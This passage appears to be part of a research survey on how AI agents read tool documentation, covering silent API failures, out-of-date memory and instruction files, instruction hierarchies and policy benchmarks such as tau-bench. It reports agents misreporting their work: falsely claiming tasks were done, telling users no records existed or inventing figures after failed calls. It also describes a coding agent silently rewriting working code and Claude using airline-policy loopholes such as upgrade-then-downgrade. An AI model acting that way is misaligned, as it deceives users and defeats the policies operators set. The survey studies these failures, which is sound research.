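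The method works only if the valid value changes the results. Li and colleagues excluded 42 of the 135 parameters they tested because the valid value made no difference. Some services may ignore these parameters whatever their value, so the method can miss silent failures. The researchers also excluded 22 because the service rejected the value they had thought was valid. The remaining 71 came from 27 vendors.

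Of the 61 calls in which the altered value broke a rule stated only in prose, 44 failed silently, compared with none of the 111 in which it broke a rule in the schema. These totals exclude 47 calls in which the service interpreted the altered value correctly.

The paper's breakdown by vendor gives a different total for prose-only rules, 64 silent failures in 82 calls. This total probably includes tests that the main count leaves out because the services responded differently to identical calls. Both counts show silent failure in most cases, but three vendors account for 35 of the 64, so the rate could be quite different for another set of vendors.

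### Why the schema result was nearly guaranteed

Li and colleagues made their calls through Monid, which checks each call against the schema before passing it on. This check produced 110 of the 111 errors, and those calls never reached the vendor. A working validator rejects whatever the schema forbids, so the zero mainly shows that the validator worked. It doesn't show that vendors who write enums handle bad values well. The 44 failures are more informative because the vendor received the bad value and could have rejected it.

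An agent that calls a vendor directly may not have this protection. *RESTifAI* (2025) describes tests of hotel software in which a service that expected text for the room type accepted a number and returned a success code. It also accepted a date range that ended before it began. RESTest, a testing tool compared with others in *Empirical Comparison of Black-box Test Case Generation Tools for RESTful APIs* (2021), counts a success code as a fault if the request broke a documented rule.

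The validator also gave better error messages. All 113 of Monid's rejections named the faulty parameter and listed the legal values, whereas all 14 vendor rejections consisted of "Invalid input: HTTP 400". An agent could use Monid's message to correct its call, but with the vendors' message, it would have to guess what was wrong.

### Twelve models and one missing list

Li and colleagues then gave twelve language models requests in everyday English and ran the models' calls on a live people-search service. They tested three parameters, none of which had an enum. The description of the department parameter was "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." The descriptions of the other two, seniority and email verification status, listed the accepted terms. In a second version of the schema, the researchers added the accepted terms as enums.

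| Parameter | Terms in the description | Silent failures, original schema | Silent failures, with enum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | One example | 88 of 88 | 0 of 89 |
| Seniority and email status | Full list | 9 of 178 | 1 of 176 |

The models were good at matching the wording of a request to the service's listed terms. When asked for people with a "verified" email address, they sent the service's term, "valid", in all 23 attempts. When asked for vice presidents, they sent "executive" in 20 of 22 attempts.

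Li and colleagues chose requests whose obvious wording the service didn't accept, so the 88 failures don't show how often ordinary requests fail. For example, the service accepted "hr" but not "human_resources", and "support" but not "customer_service". A request for marketing staff worked because "marketing" was on the service's list. The models also tended to make the same guesses. Their 815 calls across all three parameters included only 44 different calls, so the 88 failures are closer to a few mistakes repeated many times than to 88 independent results.

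With the enum, none of the department searches failed silently, but their results could still be wrong. None of the accepted terms that the researchers found by trial and error means "engineering", so a model asked for engineers had to choose something like "it" or "product". The search would then return people, many of whom might not be engineers.

The enum also changed two things at once, because it gave the model the accepted terms and let a program check the model's choice against them. Li and colleagues didn't test a full list of departments in prose. Such a list would probably have prevented most of the failures too, since the models rarely went wrong with the two parameters whose descriptions had full lists. The enum's added benefit is that a validator can catch calls that ignore the list, as 3 of 395 did.

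The original tool had about twenty parameters, but the researchers showed the models only the three they were testing. With all of them visible, two models always filled in a field whose value they couldn't know, such as the marker for the next page of results. Another invented a wildcard, putting an asterisk in every field. Agents using the full tool would therefore have more ways to fail than the models in the main experiment did.

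### Examples and closed lists

Tests on two other vendors produced no empty results of this kind. One vendor's language parameter had no documented values, and the service returned no results if a caller wrote out the language's full name. The missing list did no harm here because the models all defaulted to codes such as "en" and "fr", from a public standard that the service also followed.

The other vendor's car search had the description "Vehicle condition: used or new," but it also accepted "cpo", for certified pre-owned cars, which are used cars that have passed an inspection. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent "used" in all 23 attempts and got 21 plausible listings. Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade, meaning that the model weakens the request to fit the vocabulary in the documentation. The downgrade disappeared when they added an enum that included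 "cpo".

Their comparison of calls can't detect a downgrade, because "used" is a valid value that changes the results as it should. To notice the downgrade, someone has to compare the results with what the user asked for.

Li and colleagues conclude that "e.g." is dangerous and that a vendor unwilling to write an enum should at least write a closed list. That advice is plausible but rests on very few descriptions. The department and car parameters came from different vendors, and the researchers didn't test the same parameter with both wordings. An incomplete closed list can also do harm, as the car search shows.

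Neither error is clearly a misreading. "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'" indicates that other values exist but doesn't list them, so a model that tries "engineering" doesn't contradict the text. Grice's account of conversation somewhat supports guessing, because a cooperative author who offers one example presumably thinks the reader can work out the rest. Guessing is also reasonable when the call only reads data and costs little.

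In the car search, the models took "used or new" to be the complete list, as most people would. The description was wrong, but the models knew that the user wanted certified cars, so a faithful agent should at least have told the user that it had searched for used cars in general.

### What users were told

In another experiment, Li and colleagues let the agents see the results, try again and answer the user. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. A judge model classified the answers. In 41% of the 94, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without any caveat. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12%, the agent invented a figure, such as 120,000 people in human resources.

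Most answers included some caveat. One agent said the department value "might need to be different" but still answered zero. Li and colleagues report that agents detected 12% of the failures. This counts a failure as detected only if the agent tried again, which happened in 11 runs. An agent that told the user it suspected the filter but didn't retry therefore counts as having missed the failure.

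None of the 11 retries produced the right records. An agent looking for information security staff tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service's term was "it". Another agent, which had found no engineers, removed the department filter and got 42,619,384 records. It could have inferred that the filter was the problem, since a database that large was unlikely to contain no engineers. Instead, it tried "technology" and again found nobody.

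Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found far fewer false answers after empty results than the people search did. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for specific facts, such as an account balance, and gave it unusable tool responses. It never answered dishonestly when the response was marked as an error, but it did 8.1% of the time when the response was marked as successful but empty, and 45.3% of the time when the value was blacked out. The questions may explain the difference from the people search, because an empty result can mean "zero" when the question is how many engineers there are, but a missing balance doesn't answer how much money is in an account.

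Other evidence supports the concern that plausible wrong data is worse than an obvious failure. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents 2,100 times on tasks with deliberate faults. The agents gave a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned incomplete or altered data that looked normal, compared with 15.3% when the system denied them permission. When denied permission, they mostly reported that they couldn't get the data. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their total, $32,000, as the full revenue, which was actually $48,750.

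Warning an agent that a result is suspect may not stop it from giving a wrong answer. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) had seven models count records in a simulated catalogue that silently miscounted. The models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs, and in 70.1% when warned that the count had failed a check. When the prompt also let them answer that the count couldn't be determined, the rate fell to 18.2%. The models had apparently assumed they had to give a number.

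### Independent evidence and the limits of schemas

Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. On Product Hunt's *Monid* page, someone named Shengkun introduces himself as a co-founder, and one of the paper's authors is Shengkun Ye. The researchers argue that the results reflect badly on Monid's vendors and don't favour Monid. But a finding that Monid's gateway validator catches almost every error covered by a schema is good publicity for the gateway. The researchers have published their code, the agents' transcripts and an identifier for every call, and the study cost less than $8, so others could repeat it cheaply.

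Dip and colleagues have come closest to a replication. They sent requests to 15 public research APIs without a gateway and found silent failures in 11. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, reported 2,921,148 matches instead of 4,225. Three APIs ignored a filter when its value contained a typing error. *REST API Testing in DevOps* (2024) describes an earlier case in which testers of a healthcare application found that incorrect values in a request returned all the records with a success code.

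Dip and colleagues also gave agents documentation for nine of the APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. With this documentation, seven openly available models gave wrong answers in 89.8% of runs, and three GPT-5.6 models did so in 57.8%. With the correct documentation, the seven openly available models were right in 92.1% of runs. The agents hadn't misread the documentation. It was false, and the service didn't report the error.

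A program that rejected any parameter missing from the API's published list reduced the seven models' wrong answers to 21.0%. This supports Li and colleagues' main recommendation, since the program could catch unlisted parameters only because the list was machine-readable. But most of the remaining errors involved APIs whose filters go inside a search string, such as "human[orgn]" for human genes. A schema that treats the whole string as text can't be used to detect a wrong filter inside it.

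Rules that connect several parameters, such as one requiring the end date to come after the start date, are also hard to express in a schema. *Specification and Automated Analysis of Inter-Parameter Dependencies in Web APIs* (2020) points out that OpenAPI had no way to express such dependencies and that it encouraged API authors to describe them in prose.

Li and colleagues describe their remedy as one line of schema, which software can sometimes write from the existing prose. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve REST API Testing* (2023) describes RESTGPT, which extracts rules from descriptions and adds them to the OpenAPI document. But the description here gave only one department ("e.g. 'executive'"), so RESTGPT couldn't have produced the full list, and the vendor would have to supply the rest.

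A check during the task can reduce wrong answers when neither the schema nor the prose is reliable. Dip and colleagues gave agents the wrong date format for iNaturalist, a wildlife observation database that ignores dates it can't read. Checking parameter names didn't catch the error, because the name was correct, and every answer was wrong. They then had a program repeat each search with a different date and withhold the count if it didn't change. Wrong answers fell to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct. In the other 77.1%, the agents reported they couldn't determine the count.

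## Experiments in which documentation conflicts with memory or with other text

An agent that has used a tool before can rely on its earlier calls as well as on the documentation. The two usually agree, but they can conflict after a developer renames a field or reverses a scale. If the service still accepts calls in the old form, the agent gets no error indicating that those calls are now wrong.

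Xu and colleagues, who compared Todoist's conflicting priority scales, tested what agents do after such a change. They call the resulting failure experience rot.

### Three services that change silently

The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. The main changes were these:

| Change | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Field for participants | attendees | guests |
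| Length of an event | end_time | duration_minutes |
| Priority labels | urgent to low | p0 to p3 |
| Priority direction | 1 is highest | 4 is highest |
| Weekday numbers | 0 is Monday | 0 is Sunday |
| Month numbers | 1 is January | 0 is January |
| Duration unit | minutes | seconds |

A tool definition could show the first three changes, but the last four left it unchanged because the field was still an integer.

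Both versions returned the same success response to every call. For example, after the participants field was renamed "guests", a call that listed people under "attendees" returned success but created an event with no participants. The agent could search the current documentation or read back the stored event at any time.

In most runs, the agent first completed an earlier task, such as scheduling a meeting, and then received a similar final task. Agents with valid experience had done the earlier task on the same version as the final task, and agents with out-of-date experience had done it on the other version. A third group had no earlier task. The researchers ran six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, for a total of 12,624 runs. The table shows how often the final task succeeded.

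| What the agent could read | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete documentation, giving a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete documentation, with fields and values listed only there | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete documentation, with fields and values also in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete documentation of a number whose meaning had changed | 88% | 100% | 42% |

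The lowest figure, 23%, isn't evidence of misreading, because the user's earlier request in those runs had explained the number, for example by stating that 4 was the highest priority. Neither the definition nor the documentation contradicted that explanation. Every agent's first call used the old meaning, as a careful human's probably would have. Agents without experience used default readings. They succeeded in every run where January was month 1 and in 40% of runs where it was month 0.

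The 49% is harder to excuse, because the definition given to the agent included the current field name. One agent noticed that the definition no longer included "duration_minutes" but used it anyway, reasoning that "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

Users would rarely have found out that a run had failed, because the agent usually reported that it had done the task. It did so in 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 92% of the failed runs with incomplete documentation.

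### Why experienced agents failed

When only the documentation listed the fields, every agent without experience searched it before writing anything, but only 1% of agents with out-of-date experience did. Agents with valid experience rarely searched it either, so their perfect score came from the tool not having changed, rather than from more careful reading.

Successful runs differed from failed ones mostly in whether they included a read-back. In runs that had complete documentation and a typed tool definition but began with an outdated call, 94 of the 97 that followed the call with a read-back succeeded, while 183 of the 184 without a read-back failed. Qwen3.8-Flash read back after every call and succeeded in every run, while MiniMax-M3 never read back and succeeded in 5% of runs.

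One change did no harm. The mail service switched its default between replying to the sender and replying to everyone, but agents with out-of-date experience always specified the recipients.

Success with out-of-date experience fell as agents gained more of it, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. In tests where the final task depended on information from the earlier one, out-of-date experience also lowered success when agents kept it outside the conversation. The drop was 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, 27 when the agent had written a memory file, 20 when it retrieved parts of that file, and 30 when it had saved a reusable script. Xu and colleagues didn't test why notes lowered success less than a full conversation did.

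They also found that researchers can hide the problem by writing the agent's history themselves. When the hand-written history included a read-back step, agents copied the step and succeeded in 88% of runs instead of 46%.

### Remedies, and where to put them

Next, the researchers tried to help agents with out-of-date experience. They tested only two of the remedies with incomplete documentation.

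| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | |
| The same instruction beside the request | 99% | 25% |
| Documentation in the system prompt | 54% | |
| Documentation in the tool description | 55% | |
| Documentation beside the request | 99% | |
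| Service returns the stored object after each call | 79% | |
| Instruction to read back and correct | 91% | 69% |

Telling agents to read the documentation in the system prompt (the standing text that a developer or operator places before the conversation) lowered success. With this instruction, 98% of agents searched the documentation in the earlier task, but only 4% searched again in the final task. Having just read the old documentation probably strengthened their habit of using the old form, since 96% of their first calls used it, up from 80% without the instruction. One agent wrote that it "could search docs again" but already knew the format.

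When the researchers placed the instruction beside the request, every agent searched again. The instruction's wording also changed slightly, from "in a request" to "in this request", which made it harder to treat the earlier search as sufficient. But wording can't fully explain the result, because the documentation also worked far better beside the request, and its text was the same wherever the researchers placed it.

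Placement may also partly explain why announcing the change had a weak effect. The notice was in the tool descriptions, where even the full documentation raised success only to 55%. Xu and colleagues didn't test placing the notice beside the request.

Placement mattered more for some instructions than for others. With complete documentation, the instruction to read back was in the system prompt too, yet agents followed it in 92% of final tasks, probably because looking up a format again seems redundant, whereas each new event is a new thing to check. Read-back also works when the documentation lacks the answer, because it tests the software. However, agents made 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about three when their experience was valid. Having the service return the stored object takes fewer calls, but in 59 of the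 77 remaining failures, the agent received an object showing the wrong result and didn't correct it.

Labeling a memory file with its version is a weaker safeguard than supplying the current documentation. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the version label reduced the loss from 27 points to 20, while putting the current documentation next to the file reduced it to 10. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls version tracking essential for stored records of tool use but says developers rarely implement it.

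The researchers don't know why agents stop checking or why text beside the request has so much more effect. The services were synthetic, the tasks were short, and the agents ran in a simple loop without the planning or verification steps that some commercial products have. The rates could differ a good deal in those products.

### Memory from training

Models also remember tools from their training data, which is one reason their code contains deprecated calls. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested this by renaming parts of Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. With five items renamed, models used the new name correctly for 30% of them. With ten renamed, the share fell to 18%, and models mixed the old and new names in 35% of cases.

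Models did much better with fictional libraries that they couldn't have memorised. When the prompt included the exact rules and source files, 299 of 300 trials met at least nine of the twelve requirements. The two tests supplied different amounts of information, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that models learn an unfamiliar tool from text more easily than they accept a change to a familiar one.

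### Instruction files that contradict the code

Agents err in the other direction with instruction files and trust the text too much. An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, tells coding agents how to work in a project, and it can go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a case at the software company Supabase. For 13 days after the company's dashboard moved to version 19 of React, a library for building web interfaces, a file for agents still listed version 18.

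Mohammadi and colleagues wrote a coding standard that contradicted the working code in the same project. For example, the code might store money as whole cents while the standard called for decimal fractions. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard wherever the two conflicted, even when it required the worse practice. In another test with ten trials per condition, agents wrote the better form 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% with no standard and 0% with an outdated one, so deleting an outdated standard was better than keeping it.

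Xu and Wu studied whether agents mention the conflict. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention, such as printing messages to the screen, and the existing code consistently used another, such as writing them to a log. Two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, added a feature to each project. In half of the 320 runs, the user's own instruction file also included a sentence giving existing code precedence over documentation and instructing the agent to point out inconsistencies.

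| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Runs that reported the conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code to match the file, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict, with the sentence | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

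Claude Code told the user about the conflict but followed the file anyway. Codex CLI usually followed it without mentioning the conflict. The project's original tests failed after 17 of Codex CLI's 20 rewrites.

Whether following the file was a mistake depends on why it differs from the code. Xu and Wu designed every project so that the file was stale, but a team that had just adopted a new convention and hadn't yet converted its code could have an identical project. In that case the file would be right, and the added sentence would lead agents to continue the old practice. An agent that can't tell which case it is in and has nobody to ask can defensibly follow the file in new code and report the difference, as Claude Code did. It would not be defensible for the agent to rewrite working code without mentioning the conflict.

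Xu and Wu suggest that agents follow the file over the code because the file reaches the model as an instruction and the code as a tool result, and developers train models to prioritize instructions. The large effect of their sentence fits this explanation, but any clear rule for settling the conflict might have worked. A stricter test would deliver the same stale text sometimes as an instruction and sometimes as a tool result.

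### Descriptions that contradict their schemas

A tool definition can also contradict itself. If the description defines 1 as the highest priority but the schema has an enum running from "low" to "urgent", an agent that follows the description gets an error. If the schema instead accepts any integer from 1 to 4, an agent that misreads the description gets no error.

No published experiment seems to set a tool's description against its schema and record which one agents follow. Related studies show that models use both when choosing a tool. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), models chose between two email tools that differed only in the name of one parameter, which was "to" in one tool and "recipient_id" in the other. Five models chose the "recipient_id" tool in only 1 to 10% of cases, possibly because they inferred that it needed an identifier they didn't have.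 *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026), a security study of five models, found that a schema that fitted the request could make models more likely to choose a tool even when its description didn't fit, though this varied by model.

The schema isn't always the more reliable part of a tool's documentation. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) reports that some schemas in StableToolBench, a collection of tools for testing agents, didn't match what the servers required. An agent could pick the right tool, follow the schema and still get an error.

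### Who outranks whom

Laboratories have official rules for cases where a tool's manual contradicts the operator's instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction a level of authority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that research usually ranks the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results. This ranking is mainly a security measure, meant to prevent text on a web page from redirecting an agent.

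A document's rank in this order depends on how it reaches the agent. A manual that the agent finds with a search tool ranks as a tool result, but the same manual pasted into the user's message has the user's authority. Agents still use low-ranked documentation when no instruction conflicts with it. In the Experience Rot tests, agents told to search the manual followed what they found almost every time.

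Tool descriptions don't fit neatly into this order, because they are neither the user's words nor the result of a call. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested where they rank in practice by putting conflicting rules in two different places and recording which rule the agent obeyed. Across 916 runs with nine models, system prompts, project instruction files and user messages tied for first place, tool descriptions came next, and descriptions of reusable skills came last. Only six of the nine models individually showed exactly this ranking, and the study used just four pairs of conflicting rules. It did not measure whether the agents noticed or mentioned the conflict.

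The tie between the system prompt and the user message makes the placement effect in Experience Rot more puzzling. If authority explained the effect, documentation in the system prompt should have worked about as well as documentation beside the request, but it did no better than documentation in the tool description.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models system prompts and user messages that conflicted over matters such as formatting and word choice. Some models mostly followed the system prompt, some mostly followed the user, and for others the source of an instruction made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. The researchers could predict from its internal activity which instruction it would follow, and they raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% by altering that activity.

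Sometimes a model follows neither side of a conflict properly. *IHEval* (2025) describes a conflict between an instruction to extract the verbs from a message and one to translate a passage into Spanish. Claude 3 Sonnet gave the verbs in Spanish. It had apparently combined the two instructions into one task, so a user would have had no sign of the conflict.

Explaining the order of authority to the model has had mixed results. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) summarises earlier findings, including IHEval's, that stating the order in the prompt helps little. Xu and Wu's single sentence worked much better, perhaps because it covered the exact conflict the agent would meet, or because the agents were newer. Training can also help. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions of different rank and raised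 its average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%.

If the system prompt and the tool description disagree about a fact, such as which end of a priority scale is highest, the agent should find out which is true. The rank of the source is at most weak evidence, so better obedience doesn't settle the question. Xu and Wu separate commands from descriptions inside instruction files for the same reason. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule to follow, whereas "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, and an agent can check it.

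### Conflicts between equals

Ranking documents by authority cannot resolve a conflict between two of equal standing, such as two manuals for one service. The closest experiments use conflicting instructions rather than manuals. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) assigned five small or mid-sized models two opposing roles with equal authority, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse. The models then answered ordinary questions, such as whether to bet a day's income on a horse race.

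When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of answers. In the ordinary tasks, half of the answers did not mention it, 43% mentioned some tension, and 7% stated that the roles were incompatible. Asking directly can lead a model to look for a conflict, so the 96% figure shows that models can recognise one but does not show that they had noticed it while working.

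In 45% of the task answers, the model followed one role and dropped the other. Another 30% were compromises, but about a third of those still leaned towards one role. The preferred role varied with the subject. For instance, models asked to be both a buyer and a seller tended to favour the buyer. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that models, especially proprietary ones, were good at detecting contradictions within an instruction when asked to.

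If agents treat manuals the same way, a user will often get an answer based on one manual without learning that the other exists. The comparison is imperfect because a model can partly satisfy two roles at once, while two manuals that define the same scale in opposite directions can't both be right.

### What laboratories advise

Laboratories mostly advise developers to remove contradictions from the text they give a model. According to The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*, OpenAI warned in its GPT-5 guide that contradictory prompts could disrupt the model's reasoning, and linked to a tool that flags inconsistencies. Xu and Wu report that Anthropic, in its Claude Code documentation, asks users to remove outdated lines from their instruction files and explains how the agent handles two conflicting files. The documentation doesn't cover conflicts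 between an instruction file and the code.

This advice suits text that a developer controls, but a developer who connects an agent to a dozen outside services can't proofread all their manuals or know when one goes out of date.

The guidance for the agent itself deals more with unclear details than with contradictions. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet* tells the model not to ask for clarification but to choose the most reasonable assumption and record it for the user afterwards, because it can "always adjust later". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its current models, has no specific advice on contradictory prompts, but its sample prompts are more careful. They limit assumptions to reversible ones, tell the model to state them, and have it stop to ask before irreversible or destructive actions. An agent that followed these prompts and noticed a conflict between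 two manuals would tell the user which one it had relied on.

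## Tests of how models apply written rules and policies

Some documents set out what an agent is allowed to do with a tool rather than how the tool works. For example, an airline's booking system may let an agent change any flight, while the airline's policy allows changes only to some tickets. The software accepts forbidden changes, so only the agent's reading of the policy can prevent a mistake.

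### Serving customers under a written policy

The best-known tests of this kind are the τ-bench (tau-bench) family, which the customer service software company Sierra launched in June 2024. The first version had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*. A task runs as follows:

1. The agent receives a policy, a set of tools and access to a database of customers and their orders or flights.
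2. A second language model plays a customer with a particular request.
3. The two converse, and the agent calls tools to look up or change records.
4. A program compares the final database with the one the benchmark's authors expected.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes much the same structure in other recent tests of customer service agents. Comparing databases makes scoring easy and avoids arguments about the agent's tone, but a correct result doesn't show that the agent read the policy correctly. The agent may have refused a forbidden request only because it misread some other rule.

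The benchmark also measures consistency with a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. When the benchmark launched, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. A 61% chance of success on every task would have given a pass^8 of only about 2%, so GPT-4o must have handled some tasks reliably and failed others most of the time.

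A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added telecom tasks in which the simulated customer can also operate tools. The next version, τ³-bench, came out in March 2026, and Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks in it. Its new banking tasks come with 698 documents instead of a single policy, and some tools are mentioned only in those documents. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the banking tasks. When the researchers gave models exactly the documents each task required, success rose to only 40%, so finding the right documents was not the only difficulty. The remaining failures could come from misreading a document, drawing the wrong conclusion, or missing a step in a long procedure, and the final database doesn't show which.

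### The basic economy ticket

The release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 led to a dispute over what counts as a correct reading. In one airline task, a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to fly two days later. The policy barred changes to basic economy flights, but it also included the rule that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights".

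Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reproduces the model's reasoning. The model first noted that it couldn't change the flights, then noticed that the policy's rule about cabins allowed it to upgrade the ticket to economy. It could then change the flights, because the policy allowed this for economy tickets, though the customer would pay more. The benchmark scored this solution as a failure because the expected answer was a refusal.

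Anthropic reports two variations in the model's system card, a document describing its tests. Sometimes Claude also planned to move the customer back to basic economy after changing the flights. In other cases, it cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

The upgrade is arguably faithful to the policy, which permits each step. The rule about cabins mentions basic economy by name, so the permission can't be an oversight about that class of ticket. The upgrade may also serve the airline's purpose. Airlines commonly sell inflexible tickets cheaply so that people who want flexibility will pay more for it, and this customer would have paid more. An agent that refused would be enforcing a rule against upgrading first, which the airline never wrote. Anthropic's announcement took this view, calling the solution "insightful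 (and legitimate)".

One argument for calling it evasion is that a ban on changing flights achieves little if any agent can get around it with two calls. The words "without changing the flights" also suggest that the author was thinking of customers who would keep their flights and sit in better seats. The system card leans towards this reading, describing the result as one "the policy was designed to prevent". It adds that empathy appeared to drive the behaviour. For example, after a simulated customer mentioned a death in the family, the model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking". Sympathy is a good reason to look for a solution, but it doesn't show what the airline meant.

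The variations differ in how well they fit the policy. If the customer keeps the more expensive ticket, it is at least as plausible that the agent followed the policy as that it broke it. If the agent moves the customer back to basic economy afterwards, the customer has a basic economy ticket on new dates, which the ban rules out, and the upgrade served only to avoid the ban. Cancelling and rebooking relies on a similarly thin distinction between changing a ticket and replacing it.

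At a real airline, the safest course would have been to ask a supervisor, but the benchmark's answer key gave credit only for refusing.

When Anthropic rewrote the policy to state that the airline intended to prevent every route to a modification, Claude stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that Claude had followed the wording when it could only guess at the policy's purpose. Anthropic doesn't give figures for this test.

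Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that Opus called it a hard decision but leaned towards helping the customer, while other models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1) sided with the airline. The models were answering informal questions about a finished case, and they might act differently if they were handling it themselves.

### Correcting the answer key

The benchmark had other problems besides the loopholes. *SABER* (2025) found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks and ambiguous instructions in the retail tasks, such as "pay with the credit card" for customers with several cards on file. It corrected both sets and released them as τ-Bench Verified. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of agent test results, warns that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults in their grading or wording, and offers a version with only the other 26.

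Anthropic made its own corrections to the τ²-bench airline tasks and tested three of its models on both versions.

| Airline tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Corrected | 87.8% | 77.4% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 score about the same on the original tasks but ten points apart on the corrected ones, where the older Opus 4.1 is about level with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic fixed several kinds of error at once, so the table doesn't show how much of the change came from the loopholes. Anthropic advised against using the original airline tasks to compare models or measure how well they follow a policy.

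Sierra has since included corrections from Amazon and Anthropic in τ³-bench. They fix wrong expected actions and resolve ambiguities.

### Long rule books with one right answer

Similar faults appear in tests with longer and more technical rules. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audits nine public benchmarks in which a model must apply written rules to a case. Xiao and Cai chose the benchmarks deliberately and checked some parts more closely than others, so their findings show what can go wrong but not how often.

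RuleArena, one of the nine, has models work out taxes from the instructions on a form. One instruction requires the taxpayer to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the official answers did the subtraction but didn't change negative results to zero. In one case the subtraction gave –1,090, and the official answer was a refund of $387. A model that followed the instruction would answer that the taxpayer owed $703 and be marked wrong. Restoring the missing step changed 27 of the 300 official answers.

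Scoring programs can also accept answers that break the rules. In a task from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, the agent has to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies that gave the right totals but reversed the judgments about the budget, which received full credit. A scheduling task in WorkArena++ limits the gap between requests to one hour, but its scoring program allows 24 hours.

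Errors like these have a definite correction because the rule is clear, but other cases do not. PolicyGuardBench asks whether a summary of an agent's actions violates a policy. Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of identical questions with conflicting official answers in its stricter test set. A model that always answers the same question the same way must get at least 61 of these questions wrong. That is about half a percent of the 11,545 test questions, so it hardly affects the score. But nobody can tell from the question alone which answer is right, because the summary may have left out the detail that decided it.

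When a benchmark's designers find a task with two defensible answers, they usually remove it or rewrite the policy so that only one answer is defensible. Both changes make the scores fairer, but they also stop the benchmark from testing how an agent handles an unclear rule. A model that scores 100% on the revised benchmark can apply clear rules, but it may still pick one meaning of an unclear rule without noticing the other.

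A benchmark can keep such cases if it accepts more than one kind of answer. ShARC, also in the audit, lets a model either answer a question about a rule or ask for the missing information. Even this format is hard to score. Xiao and Cai found two ShARC questions with identical text, but the official answer was "No" for one and a request for clarification for the other. The questions differed only in a note that the model couldn't see.

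### Principles that judges read differently

The rules that laboratories write for their own models are often much vaguer than an airline's policy. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model critiques and compares responses according to written principles, and its judgments become training data. If models interpret a principle differently, the choice of judging model affects what the trained model learns.

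In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, Luxi He, Nimra Nadeem and colleagues measured how often models disagree about whether a response complies with a written rule. They adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule requiring a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in over 85% of them.

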